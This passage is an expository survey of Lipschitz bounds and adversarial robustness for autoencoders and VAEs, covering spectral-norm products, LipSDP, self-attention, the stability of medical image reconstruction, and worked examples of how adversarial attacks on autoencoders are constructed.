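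The reconstruction loss therefore does not favour one latent scale over another. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) raises this as a problem for autoencoders that penalise large latent values. The latents can become arbitrarily small while the decoder's weights grow to match, unless something restricts those weights. One old restriction is to tie the weights, so that the decoder uses the transpose of the encoder's matrix. According to *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (2011), this rules out simply shrinking the encoder and expanding the decoder.

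Without such a restriction, the scale can shift during training. In *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022), an autoencoder with five hidden sigmoid units learned to reconstruct greyscale photographs. Its encoder weights shrank and its decoder weights grew, because a sigmoid is nearly linear for small inputs. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) describes a more general drift towards larger decoder scales when the latent is smaller than the input. The encoder's gradient depends only on the part of the reconstruction error that a different latent could correct, while the decoder's gradient also depends on the rest, which is usually larger when there is a bottleneck. Measuring only the encoder's constant during such training could make the drift look like growing robustness.

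In a VAE, the KL term and the sampling noise fix the scale of the latent space. If μ and σ are both multiplied by s and the decoder compensates, the reconstructions stay the same but the KL term changes. For each coordinate, the average KL term is lowest when s makes the average of μ² + σ² over the data equal 1 after scaling.

The effect of a shift in μ depends on its size relative to the noise's standard deviation, σ. If a perturbation shifts μ by 0.1, the clean and attacked latents come from almost the same distribution when σ is 0.5, but from distributions ten standard deviations apart when σ is 0.01. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, by Camuto and colleagues, accordingly identifies a small encoder Jacobian norm and a large encoder variance as the two main contributors to robustness.

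The noise also makes reconstructions vary without an attack, so the composition bound cannot simply be a multiple of ‖δ‖. Barrett and colleagues instead bound the probability of a large difference between two reconstructions. Their bound uses separate Lipschitz constants for the decoder, the encoder's mean and the encoder's spread, along with the size of σ, which contributes even when δ is zero.

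### Multiplying the constants of the layers

The simplest way to estimate L_E and L_D for deep networks is to apply the composition bound layer by layer. A layer that multiplies by a matrix has a Lipschitz constant equal to the matrix's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. Common activation functions such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid have constants of at most 1. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

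Power iteration finds each spectral norm with little computation. It starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, and rescales it to length 1 after each step, so that the direction M stretches most comes to dominate. For convolutional layers, whose matrices are too large to write out, Scaman and Virmaux perform the same multiplication with the software that computes gradients for training. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. By the sum rule in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), the result, x + f(x), has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L_f, where L_f is the constant of f. Ten such blocks in sequence with L_f = 1 give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

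The product can be too high even for a tiny network. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x| with a first matrix that maps x to (x, −x) and a second that adds the two hidden units. Each matrix has a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms gives an upper bound of 2 on the network's Lipschitz constant. The actual constant is 1, because the two units are never active together.

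The product of the matrices' spectral norms equals a deep network's Lipschitz constant only if each activation layer carries the most stretched direction of one matrix into the most stretched direction of the next. Scaman and Virmaux considered an idealised network in which these directions are random and each matrix has one dominant singular value. In that network, each activation layer makes the product too high by a factor of at least about π. These factors multiply, so for five matrices, which have four activation layers between them, the product is at least about 100 times too high.

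They also trained small networks on data with two input variables, where a fine grid of points approximates the true constant well. They compared this approximation with the product and with SeqLip, their tighter bound, which uses the worst activation pattern between each pair of neighbouring matrices.

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
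| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

From 4 to 10 layers, the product grew almost 600-fold, while the grid estimate did not quite triple. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million and an approximate version of SeqLip gave 5.5 million. Scaman and Virmaux thought the product was probably well above the true constant but could not check, because a grid is impossible with so many inputs. Numbers this large are of very little use for predicting how a network behaves under attack.

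### Why exact computation is hard

Each ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, depending on its input. In a network with two weight matrices M₁ and M₂, each pattern of slopes reduces the network to a single matrix, M₂ · diag(pattern) · M₁. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of these matrices over all patterns that some input produces. A computer can check every pattern for 20 hidden units, where there are about a million, but 100 units have about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

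Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant of such a network exactly is NP-hard. They showed that an algorithm for it would also solve another NP-hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the constant exactly for all such networks in time polynomial in their size. This worst-case result does not rule out good bounds. Because exact computation is so hard, a published "Lipschitz constant" of a deep autoencoder is nearly always a bound or an estimate, and readers need to know which one they have been given.

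### Semidefinite bounds

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, a method that gives tighter upper bounds by treating the layers together. Suppose the input to one hidden unit changes by a and its output by b. For ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, b always lies between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for weights λᵢ ≥ 0, one for each hidden unit, and a number ρ such that

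‖change in output‖² − ρ‖change in input‖² + 2 Σ λᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ 0

for every change in the input and all values of the bᵢ. Since the sum is never negative for the real network, the first two terms together cannot be positive, and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalues. Finding the smallest ρ that satisfies it is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to its global minimum.

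In the network for |x|, changing x by u changes the inputs to the two units by u and −u, and the output by b₁ + b₂. With ρ = 1 and both weights equal to 1, the left side of the condition simplifies to −(u − b₁ + b₂)², which is never positive. LipSDP therefore proves a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is exact, whereas the product of the norms gave 2.

On MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues believed the LipSDP bounds were almost exact because they were close to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which the researchers treated as a lower bound. For a ReLU network, that norm is a valid lower bound only if some input activates all the units at once. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of its two weight matrices is 2. Closeness to this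 norm is therefore weaker evidence that the bounds are almost exact than it seems.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants of the method. The most accurate added conditions that link pairs of units, but its bounds can be wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample in which this variant returns an arbitrarily small "bound" for a function shaped like a cosine. The variants with one weight per unit or one per layer remain valid.

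LipSDP is also limited by network size. With one optimization variable per unit, it took 5 seconds to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for 3,000 units. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 256 by 256 image has about four million units. Fazlyab and colleagues bounded a network of 50,000 units by cutting it into pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, but the product is loose when the directions that successive pieces stretch most don't line up. Cutting an autoencoder at the latent gives the product L_D · L_E again. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, despite later progress, methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the product of norms.

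The method is practical on small networks. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Autoencoder-based Koopman Operator*, Kim, Quan and Chung (2023) applied it to the decoder of an autoencoder that predicts an oscillator's motion. The encoder maps the oscillator's two state variables to a larger latent in which the motion is approximately linear, a linear model predicts the next latent, and the decoder turns the prediction back into a state. The bounds on the decoder's Lipschitz constant were 1.69, 2.20 and 2.79 for 20, 60 and 100 hidden units. They multiplied the bound by the possible error in the latent to get a region around each predicted state, and the true state lay inside this region at all four times they plotted.

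The decoder's constant alone is the right quantity here because the error arises in the latent space. Rescaling that space would change the error and the constant by inverse factors, leaving their product unchanged. However, the guarantee assumes that the latent error is no larger than the largest one in a dataset, which a new trajectory could exceed. The printed matrix condition also multiplies two matrices that LipSDP adds, so the three numbers are proven bounds only if the software used LipSDP's original condition.

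### Estimates from samples and bounds near one image

Computing the Jacobian's largest singular value at many inputs and taking the maximum requires less computation. Each value is at most the true constant, so the maximum is a lower bound, which will be too low if the samples miss a steeper region. In the 10-layer network from the table, the steepest training point gave 10.0 and simulated annealing, a randomised search for the maximum, gave 5.8, but the grid found 17.1. Only the grid showed that the other two values were too low, and no grid is available for this check in a latent or image space with many dimensions. Fazlyab and colleagues likewise object that methods that estimate local constants from sampled gradients are not guaranteed to give an upper bound.

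Guaranteed local bounds are also possible. Bound propagation computes the range of values that each unit can receive while the input stays in a given ball. A ReLU has slope 1 if its range is entirely positive and slope 0 if it is entirely negative, so only the slopes of the other units remain uncertain. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that this approach gives little information when the ball is large. For a small enough ball, an algorithm can find the local constant to any accuracy in polynomial time. We can see why with a ReLU network. If no unit switches on or off inside the ball, the network is linear there and its local constant is the spectral norm of a single matrix. Whether a realistic perturbation budget is small enough depends on the network and the image.

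### Self-attention has no global constant

All these methods assume that each layer has a Lipschitz constant, but dot-product self-attention does not have one. This layer is the central component of transformers, and hence of masked autoencoders. It replaces each vector in a sequence with a weighted average of all the vectors. The weights depend on the dot products between the vectors, and a softmax makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1.

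Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer has no global constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each vector is a single number. Output i is then the average of x₁, …, x_N with weights proportional to exp(a · xᵢ · xⱼ), where a is a learned number other than zero. If xᵢ = 0, all the weights equal 1/N. A small increase in xᵢ shifts weight towards the larger inputs (if a is positive), and the average rises faster the more spread out the inputs are. The derivative of output i with respect to xᵢ at this point is

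1/N + a · (variance of the inputs).

With a = 1 and inputs 0, t and −t, this is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. The inputs can be arbitrarily far apart, so no single number bounds the slope.

Pixels, however, lie between 0 and 1, and any function with a continuous derivative has a finite Lipschitz constant on such a bounded set. The theorem therefore does not show that an image autoencoder with self-attention is fragile. But bounding the autoencoder by the product of its layer constants requires a limit on the values reaching each attention layer, and those values depend on the layers before it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews bounds that hold within a ball and grow with the length of the sequence and the norm of the input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih also designed a variant that computes the attention weights from distances instead of dot products.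 It has a global Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm, with a bound that grows roughly as √N · log N.

### What a small or large bound implies

If L_D · L_E is proven to be at most 2, no perturbation of norm 0.1 can change the output by more than 0.2, and damage of 1 requires a perturbation of norm at least 0.5. This holds against every attack. How much protection the bound gives depends on the norm used to set the perturbation budget. If every pixel may change by 0.05, the bound permits damage of 2.8 on an MNIST digit and 44 on a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. A small bound doesn't guarantee good reconstruction, since a decoder that always returns the same grey picture has a constant of zero. Accurate reconstruction limits how small the constants can be.

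A large bound does not show that an autoencoder is vulnerable. The layer-by-layer calculation may have inflated it, the encoder and decoder may be misaligned as in autoencoder A, or the latent coordinates may be badly scaled. For the same reasons, comparing bounds does not show which of two autoencoders is more vulnerable. If an autoencoder has a bound of 5 and a true constant above 1, it is more vulnerable than A, whose bound is 30.

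Even the exact constant can overstate the danger. A function that rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.001 and is flat elsewhere has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. For a perturbation of 0.1, the bound allows damage of 100, but the function can never change by more than 1. The steep interval may also lie far from any input that occurs in practice. Showing that an autoencoder is vulnerable at a particular image therefore requires finding a harmful perturbation of that image. A perturbation of norm 0.1 that causes damage of 2 shows the vulnerability and also proves that the product L_D · L_E is at least 20.

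## How smooth an accurate reconstruction can be

An autoencoder that reproduces its inputs has to respond to the differences between them, so its Lipschitz constant cannot be arbitrarily small. Accuracy usually requires a constant of only about 1, not one large enough to leave the autoencoder open to attack. Systems that rebuild an image from incomplete measurements need a much larger constant.

### Lower bounds from accuracy

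Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds two inputs x and x′ with a reconstruction error of at most e each. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − Y(x)‖ + ‖Y(x) − Y(x′)‖ + ‖Y(x′) − x′‖

  ≤ ‖Y(x) − Y(x′)‖ + 2e.

The two outputs are therefore at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2e apart. The composition bound says that they are at most L_D · L_E · ‖x − x′‖ apart, so

L_D · L_E ≥ 1 − 2e/‖x − x′‖.

If two images are 10 apart and each is reconstructed with an error of 1, the product of the encoder's and decoder's Lipschitz constants must be at least 0.8. Perfect reconstruction raises this minimum only to 1, and an autoencoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1 never amplifies a perturbation.

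The decoder alone can face a much stricter requirement. Its outputs are at most L_D · ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ apart, which gives

L_D ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2e)/‖E(x) − E(x′)‖.

If the encoder places the same two images 0.1 apart, the decoder's Lipschitz constant must be at least 8/0.1 = 80. An accurate decoder must be steep wherever the encoder places different inputs close together.

A steep decoder is harmless if the encoder shrinks every difference between inputs by the same factor, because this only changes the units of the latent. It becomes dangerous when the encoder shrinks the difference between x and x′ but responds strongly to some other change in the input. Suppose adding a faint pattern, absent from all the training images, moves the latent from E(x) toward E(x′) by twice the pattern's norm. Adding the pattern to x with a norm of 0.05 then moves the latent the full 0.1 to E(x′) and changes the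 output by at least 8. Accurate reconstruction of the data allows such a pattern, as the example with the unused third input showed, but does not require one.

### Nearest-point projections

An ideal autoencoder would return every data point unchanged and send any other input to the nearest data point. If the data fill a flat surface, this map is a linear projection (plus a constant shift if the surface does not pass through the origin). Like autoencoder A, it can remove part of a perturbation but never amplifies it, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

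Curved data are harder to reconstruct smoothly. If the data form a circle of radius 1 in the plane, the nearest-point projection divides each input by its distance from the centre. It doubles a small sideways step at radius 0.5 and multiplies it by 100 at radius 0.01, and this factor grows without bound as the radius approaches zero. At the centre, every point of the circle is equally near, so there is no unique nearest point.

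The mathematician Herbert Federer introduced a quantity that extends this example to other shapes. The reach R of a set is the largest distance such that every point closer to the set than R has exactly one nearest point in it. The unit circle has a reach of 1. *On the structure of sets with positive reach* (2016) restates an inequality of Federer's that limits how sharply such a set can bend. If a and b are points of the set and v is a vector at right angles to the set at a, then

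⟨b − a, v⟩ ≤ ‖b − a‖² · ‖v‖/(2R),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. A bound on the projection follows in a few lines. Let x and x′ lie within distance r < R of the set, with nearest points a and b. Applying the inequality at a with v = x − a, and at b with v = x′ − b, and adding the results gives

‖b − a‖² − ⟨b − a, x′ − x⟩ ≤ (r/R) · ‖b − a‖².

The dot product is at most ‖b − a‖ · ‖x′ − x‖, so

‖b − a‖ ≤ R/(R − r) · ‖x′ − x‖.

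For the unit circle and r = 0.5, the factor is 2, as before. For data with a reach of 5 and a perturbation budget of 1, it is 1.25. Closed convex sets have infinite reach, as *On geometric properties of sets of positive reach in E^d* notes, so their factor is 1. A set has a small reach if it bends sharply or if two separate parts of it nearly touch. For example, a gap of 0.2 between two clusters of images limits the reach to 0.1. We can't compute the factor for real photographs without an estimate of their reach.

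A small reach does less harm than the formula suggests when the attacker perturbs a clean data point x. The nearest data point to x + δ is at most ‖δ‖ away, because x itself is at that distance, so the output lies within 2‖δ‖ of x. On the circle, a perturbation of norm 1 can push a data point to the centre, where the projection is infinitely steep, but the output still moves by at most 2. The steep region helps an attacker mainly when the clean input is far from the data.

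### When the latent is too small

These projections show that accurate and stable maps exist, but an autoencoder can implement one only if its latent space has enough dimensions. The circle needs two. Any continuous encoder E with a single output gives some pair of opposite points p and −p the same value, because E(p) − E(−p) changes sign as p moves halfway round the circle. The decoder then returns the same output for both points, which are 2 apart, so at least one of them has a reconstruction error of 1 or more.

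The training data may not include p and −p. Suppose the autoencoder perfectly reconstructs 100 evenly spaced points on the circle, spaced h = 0.063 apart. Some training point lies within h/2 of p and another within h/2 of −p. These two training points are at least 2 − h apart, and so are their reconstructions. But each reconstruction is within L · h/2 of the shared output for p and −p, where L is the autoencoder's Lipschitz constant. Therefore L · h ≥ 2 − h, so L is at least about 31 with 100 points and at least 317 with 1,000. In this case, accurate reconstruction does require a large Lipschitz constant, because the bottleneck merges inputs that it should keep apart.

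### Rebuilding an image from incomplete measurements

Medical scanners lose information in a similar way. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the scanner measures some of the image's Fourier coefficients, which are the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image. Measuring fewer of them shortens the scan. In computed tomography (CT), the measurements are sums along lines through the body. In both cases, a computer has to solve an inverse problem, which means reconstructing the image x from the measurements Ax, where the matrix A describes the scanner.

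*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; published in *SIAM Review* in 2025) traces the difficulty to the kernel of A, the set of images whose measurements are all zero. Adding any of these images to x leaves the measurements unchanged. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values, so a scan that measures a quarter of the coefficients has a kernel of 49,152 dimensions.

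Let Ψ be a map that rebuilds images from measurements. If it rebuilds x and x′ with an error of at most e each, the triangle inequality gives

Lipschitz constant of Ψ ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2e)/‖A(x − x′)‖.

If two images are 10 apart, their measurements are 0.1 apart, and Ψ reconstructs each image with an error of at most 1, then the Lipschitz constant of Ψ must be at least 80. For an autoencoder that reconstructs the same images equally well, the lower bound is only 0.8, because its inputs are the images themselves, which are 10 apart.

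The theorem of Gottschling and colleagues uses one number η to bound both the reconstruction error and the difference in measurements, and shows that Ψ then has a local Lipschitz constant of at least (‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/η around Ax. For images 10 apart, lowering η from 1 to 0.1 raises this lower bound from 8 to 98, so greater accuracy on such a pair makes the map less stable. The theorem applies even if the kernel of A contains only zero, because A only has to nearly erase the difference between two images.

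Accepting a larger error lowers the bound. In the example with measurements 0.1 apart, allowing an error of 4 lowers it from 80 to 20, and allowing an error of 5 removes it. This fits *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022), which accepts the theoretical evidence that highly accurate networks are unstable but proves that networks can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise is high.

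Classical methods based on sparsity avoid the problem differently, by looking for an image that has only a few large coefficients in a suitable transform. Under certain conditions on A, two sparse images with almost the same measurements must be almost the same image, so the troublesome pairs do not occur among the images that these methods are guaranteed to recover.

A reconstruction can also be stable and wrong. Gottschling and colleagues prove that if a stable Ψ rebuilds an image containing a detail whose measurements under A are small, it will also add that detail when the image lacks it. For example, if Ψ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, rebuilds the image with the detail to within 0.1, and the detail's measurements have norm 0.1, then Ψ's reconstruction of the image without the detail still contains it to within 0.3. They demonstrated this by training a network to recover a brain scan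 with two artificial details, a Mickey Mouse figure in the kernel of A and a thumb with large measurements. When the network later received scans without the figure, it drew the figure anyway, but it handled the thumb correctly.

### Experiments on medical scanners

The theory followed an experimental study, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, by Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), which appeared in *PNAS* in 2020. They tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT, chosen for strong performance and varied designs. In the first test, they searched for a tiny perturbation that changed the reconstruction as much as possible. In the second, they added small but visible details, such as card symbols and lettering, and checked whether these appeared in the reconstruction. In the third, they varied the number of measurements, since more measurements should improve the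 image.

| Network | Tiny perturbations | Added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Better |
| AUTOMAP | Severe distortion | Preserved | Not possible |
| MRI-VN | Substantial artefacts | Partly lost | No improvement |
| Med 50 | Moderately unstable | – | Worse |
| Ell 50 | – | All lost | Worse |
| DAGAN | – | Heavily blurred | Worse |

(A dash marks a test for which the main text describes no result.)

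For Deep MRI, the smallest perturbation was invisible but caused artefacts that looked like plausible anatomy. Larger perturbations made the reconstruction almost unrecognisable, which a doctor would at least notice. For AUTOMAP, Antun and colleagues added a faint heart symbol to a brain scan and perturbed the measurements directly. The heart disappeared from the reconstruction as the perturbation grew.

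They gave the same perturbed data to established sparsity-based methods, which were hardly affected, and concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods". The comparison was uneven because they had optimised every perturbation against a network. The result shows that the perturbed data still contained enough information for a good reconstruction, but it doesn't show how well the sparsity-based methods would handle perturbations optimised against them.

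### Attacking the classical methods too

Genzel, Macdonald and März ran that missing attack in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Their classical method was total-variation minimisation, which favours images made of nearly uniform patches and is provably stable under suitable conditions. It searches for its result iteratively, so they wrote out a limited number of iterations as a chain of operations and differentiated through the chain. They then attacked the classical method and more than 25 networks with perturbations of equal norm, on tasks ranging from one-dimensional signals and MNIST digits to synthetic CT scans and real knee MRI scans.

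In every task, Genzel and colleagues found networks to be at least as robust as total-variation minimisation. On the knee scans, where A kept about 17 per cent of the coefficients, the networks had lower errors across the range of attacks. Strong attacks on synthetic images made a network draw false ellipses, but total-variation minimisation drew the same ellipses from the same perturbed measurements. Genzel and colleagues concluded that the attack had added real features to the measurements, much as some of Kos and colleagues' attacks on house numbers had partly redrawn the digit. Perturbations optimised against total-variation minimisation did not transfer to the networks.

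Noise in the training measurements affected how stable the networks were. Genzel and colleagues normally added random noise to these measurements. When they trained one network on MNIST without it, the network's error rose sharply at an adversarial noise level of about 15 per cent. Gottschling and colleagues built on this experiment by training three networks on noiseless, slightly noisy and very noisy MRI measurements. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, and the one trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable, as one would expect from their theorem.

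Genzel and colleagues suggested that the lack of training noise could explain the earlier instabilities, but it cannot fully explain them, because Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP's training data contained added noise. Genzel and colleagues also found evidence that the kernel plays a role. When they replaced a radial pattern of measurements with parallel lines, vertical image features came closer to the kernel, and both the networks and the classical method became easier to attack.

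A stable reconstruction did not protect a classifier that used it. Genzel and colleagues reconstructed MNIST digits from 300 measurements each, passed them to a classifier and ran an attack to change the classifier's label. The label changed while the reconstructed digit was still readable, both for reconstructions by a network and for those by total-variation minimisation.

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compared two trained networks, a sparsity-based method and an untrained network fitted to each scan separately. They computed perturbations for each method on ten knee scans, using a quarter of the usual measurements, and applied every perturbation to all four methods. Each method was vulnerable to the perturbations computed for it. Those computed for one of the trained networks, a U-net, had only a mild effect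 on the sparsity-based method, and vice versa. This explains how Antun and colleagues could see a classical method withstand perturbations that ruined a network's reconstructions.

Darestani and colleagues declined to rank the methods, because their search might have found the worst perturbation for one method and missed it for another. The same caution applies to the favourable results of Genzel and colleagues. Gottschling and colleagues accept that sparsity-based methods can also be unstable, but they cite other work in which these methods withstood worst-case noise, and suggest that the implementation matters. They add that A may have been moderately ill-conditioned in the experiments of Darestani and colleagues, which would make any accurate method sensitive.

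The two later studies undermine the claim that networks are generally less stable than classical methods, but the particular networks that Antun and colleagues tested did fail. The studies are also consistent with the theorem, which applies to any method that recovers two different images from nearly identical measurements. Theoretical work has continued with *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), which examines the limits of reconstruction and ways to assess hallucinations, and cites a 2025 paper by Gottschling and others on computable accuracy bounds.

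### Replacing the scanner with an encoder

The decoder of an autoencoder also solves an inverse problem, with the encoder in place of the scanner. Replacing Ax by E(x) in the argument gives the lower bound on L_D from the start of this section. The result about false details also applies to autoencoders. If the encoder gives almost the same latent to a scan with a tumour and to the same scan without it, a smooth decoder must reconstruct at least one of them incorrectly.

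Accuracy need not make an autoencoder unstable when the attacker changes its input. To turn x into x′, the attacker has to change the input by the full distance of 10, however close together the latents are. A smaller perturbation would have to move the latent the same way, and accuracy on the data does not imply that one exists. Also, the scanner's physics and the measurement pattern fix A, whereas training determines the encoder, which can keep different images apart if the latent has enough dimensions. The circle with one latent number is an example where it has too few.

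The inequality alone therefore cannot explain the loss of quality that Barrett and colleagues measured in Lipschitz-constrained VAEs, unless the constraint pushes L_D · L_E below about 1.

The inverse-problem argument applies fully when someone can alter the latent directly, for example by corrupting a compressed image in transit. If two images 10 apart have latents 0.1 apart, changing the latent by 0.1 is enough to replace one image with the other. How serious this is depends on the scale of the latent, because 0.1 may be far above one compression system's rounding error and far below another's.

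## How attacks on autoencoders are built

Someone who can alter the latent in transit needs to attack only the decoder. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* studies this case by searching for a small change to the latent that ruins the decoded picture or turns it black. Most other attacks assume that the attacker can change only the input, and so can affect the output only through the encoder. The attacker must still choose whether to optimise the latent or the output, whether to aim at a target, and how to measure distance. These choices can change a robustness score more than replacing the autoencoder does.

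### Four objectives

| Attack | Objective | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted latent | minimise Δ(E(x + δ), E(t)) + C‖δ‖ | Encoder, target t |
| Targeted output | minimise Δ(Y(x + δ), t) + C‖δ‖ | Encoder, decoder, target t |
| Untargeted latent | maximise Δ(E(x + δ), E(x)) with ‖δ‖ ≤ c | Encoder, budget c |
| Maximum damage | maximise Δ(Y(x + δ), Y(x)) with ‖δ‖ ≤ c | Encoder, decoder, budget c |

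Here Δ is a distance and C is the price of distortion, as in the attack of 2016.

A latent attack saves computation by not running the decoder during its search. It assumes that a change in the latent produces a matching change in the output. This assumption is safe if a targeted attack brings the latent all the way to the target's latent, because the decoder then outputs the target's reconstruction. An untargeted attack has no target latent to reach, so the assumption can fail. For example, with the encoder (3x₁, x₂), the decoder (z₁/3, 5z₂) and a perturbation budget of 0.1, the untargeted latent attack changes x₁, which moves the latent by 0.3 but the output by only 0.1. The maximum-damage attack changes x₂, which moves the latent by only 0.1 but the output by 0.5.

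Untargeted attacks need a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, rather than a penalty on it. With only a penalty, the search can keep increasing the perturbation, as it did for Kos and colleagues.

The name "maximum damage" has had several meanings. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, by Camuto and colleagues, introduced it for an attack that maximises the distance from the attacked reconstruction to the original image x, not to its clean reconstruction Y(x). The two distances differ by at most the clean reconstruction error, so they are nearly equal for an accurate autoencoder. *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) uses the same name for an untargeted latent attack, which can pick a quite different perturbation, as in the example above. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors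 Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) pairs an untargeted latent attack with one that maximises reconstruction error, the distance between the attacked input and its own reconstruction, rather than output damage.

### A targeted latent attack, step by step

Suppose a VAE has two input pixels and one latent coordinate. Its encoder outputs the mean μ = 2x₁ + x₂ and a constant spread σ = 0.5. The clean image is (0.2, 0.2), which gives μ = 0.6, and the attacker wants the picture that the decoder draws at μ = 1.6. When both spreads are equal, the KL divergence is (μ − μₜ)²/(2σ²), where μₜ is the target's mean. Here that is 2(μ − 1.6)². With the price C set to zero, the attack runs as follows:

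1. Encode the target image once and store μₜ = 1.6 and its spread.
2. Set δ to zero. Unlike a maximum-damage attack, a targeted attack can start there, because its gradient is not zero at the clean image.
3. Encode x + δ and compute the KL divergence to the target. On the first pass it is 2.
4. Compute the gradient with respect to δ, which by the chain rule is 4(μ − μₜ) times the encoder's Jacobian (2, 1). This gives (−8, −4).
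5. Move δ against the gradient with a step size of 0.02, to (0.16, 0.08), and clip any pixel that has left the valid range. The mean rises to 1.0 and the divergence falls to 0.72.
6. Return to step 3. Each pass closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap, so after ten passes less than 1 per cent of it is left.
7. Decode the result to see the picture.

The perturbation settles at (0.4, 0.2), with a norm of 0.45. A positive C makes the search stop earlier, at the point where a larger perturbation would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the mismatch with the target. With C = 1, the mean stops 0.11 short of the target and the norm is 0.40. With any C above 8.9, the attacker's best option is to leave the image unchanged. Researchers therefore repeat the attack with many values of C.

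In a real encoder, the Jacobian changes from step to step and the spread depends on the input, so the search follows a curved path and can get stuck. The attack still uses the same loop, which Kos and colleagues ran for 1,000 iterations with Adam.

### How the choice of distance changes the attack

In a VAE, the encoder outputs a distribution, so the attacker can compare latents in several ways. For example, one latent coordinate might have μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 on the clean image. One perturbation might shift the mean to 0.5, while another of equal size keeps the mean at 0 but raises σ to 1.

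| Distance from the clean latent | Mean shifted by 0.5 | Spread widened to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 between the means | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wasserstein | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Symmetric KL | 12.5 | 24.5 |

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions in one dimension, its usual quadratic form is the square root of (change in mean)² + (change in standard deviation)². Symmetric KL is the average of the KL divergences in both directions.

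An untargeted attack that maximizes Wasserstein distance or symmetric KL divergence would increase σ, the spread of the encoder's latent distribution. If the decoder uses only the mean, μ, as in many evaluations, this would not change the reconstruction. Camuto and colleagues found that most of the damage to their models came through μ, so an attack that raises its objective through σ may waste much of its perturbation budget.

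KL has an advantage in targeted attacks because it gives more weight to the coordinates that affect the picture. When the two distributions have the same spread σ, KL divides the squared shift between their means by 2σ², so a shift of 0.1 counts as 0.5 when σ is 0.1 but only as 0.005 when σ is 1. A coordinate that stays close to the prior for every image, with a mean near 0 and a spread near 1, carries almost no information for the decoder, and KL gives it little weight. This may explain why Tabacof and colleagues had more success with KL than with L2 on their VAEs, while L2 was enough for plain autoencoders, which have no spread.

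The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. If their means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1 for the attacked distribution and 0.1 for the target, the divergence is 97 in one order and 2.3 in the other. Symmetric KL averages the two values, so the order no longer matters, but the larger value still dominates the average.

Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors. Doubling every number in one latent vector changes its L2 distance from another but not its cosine distance, so an attack based on cosine distance has to change the proportions between the numbers. According to Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, cosine distance is common in attacks on diffusion-based models. They exclude symmetric KL from their tests because most intermediate layers and final outputs are not probability distributions.

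### Three attacks on a VAE-GAN

Kos and colleagues used the same optimiser for all three attacks and varied the loss. They also varied the weight on the distortion penalty, which on MNIST was 0.001 for the classifier attack and 1 for the other two. They tested VAEs and VAE-GANs but reported mainly on the VAE-GANs, whose reconstructions were better.

- For the classifier attack, they froze the VAE-GAN and trained a small classifier on its latents (50 numbers per digit on MNIST). They then searched for an input that the classifier assigned to the wanted digit.
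- For the output attack, they reused the VAE's training loss but compared the attacked reconstruction with the target's reconstruction.
- For the latent attack, they minimised the L2 distance to a target latent, which came either from one image or from the average of many.

Averaging lets the attacker design a target. For example, an attacker can choose zeros with thin strokes and little slant to aim for a thin, upright zero without having a picture of one.

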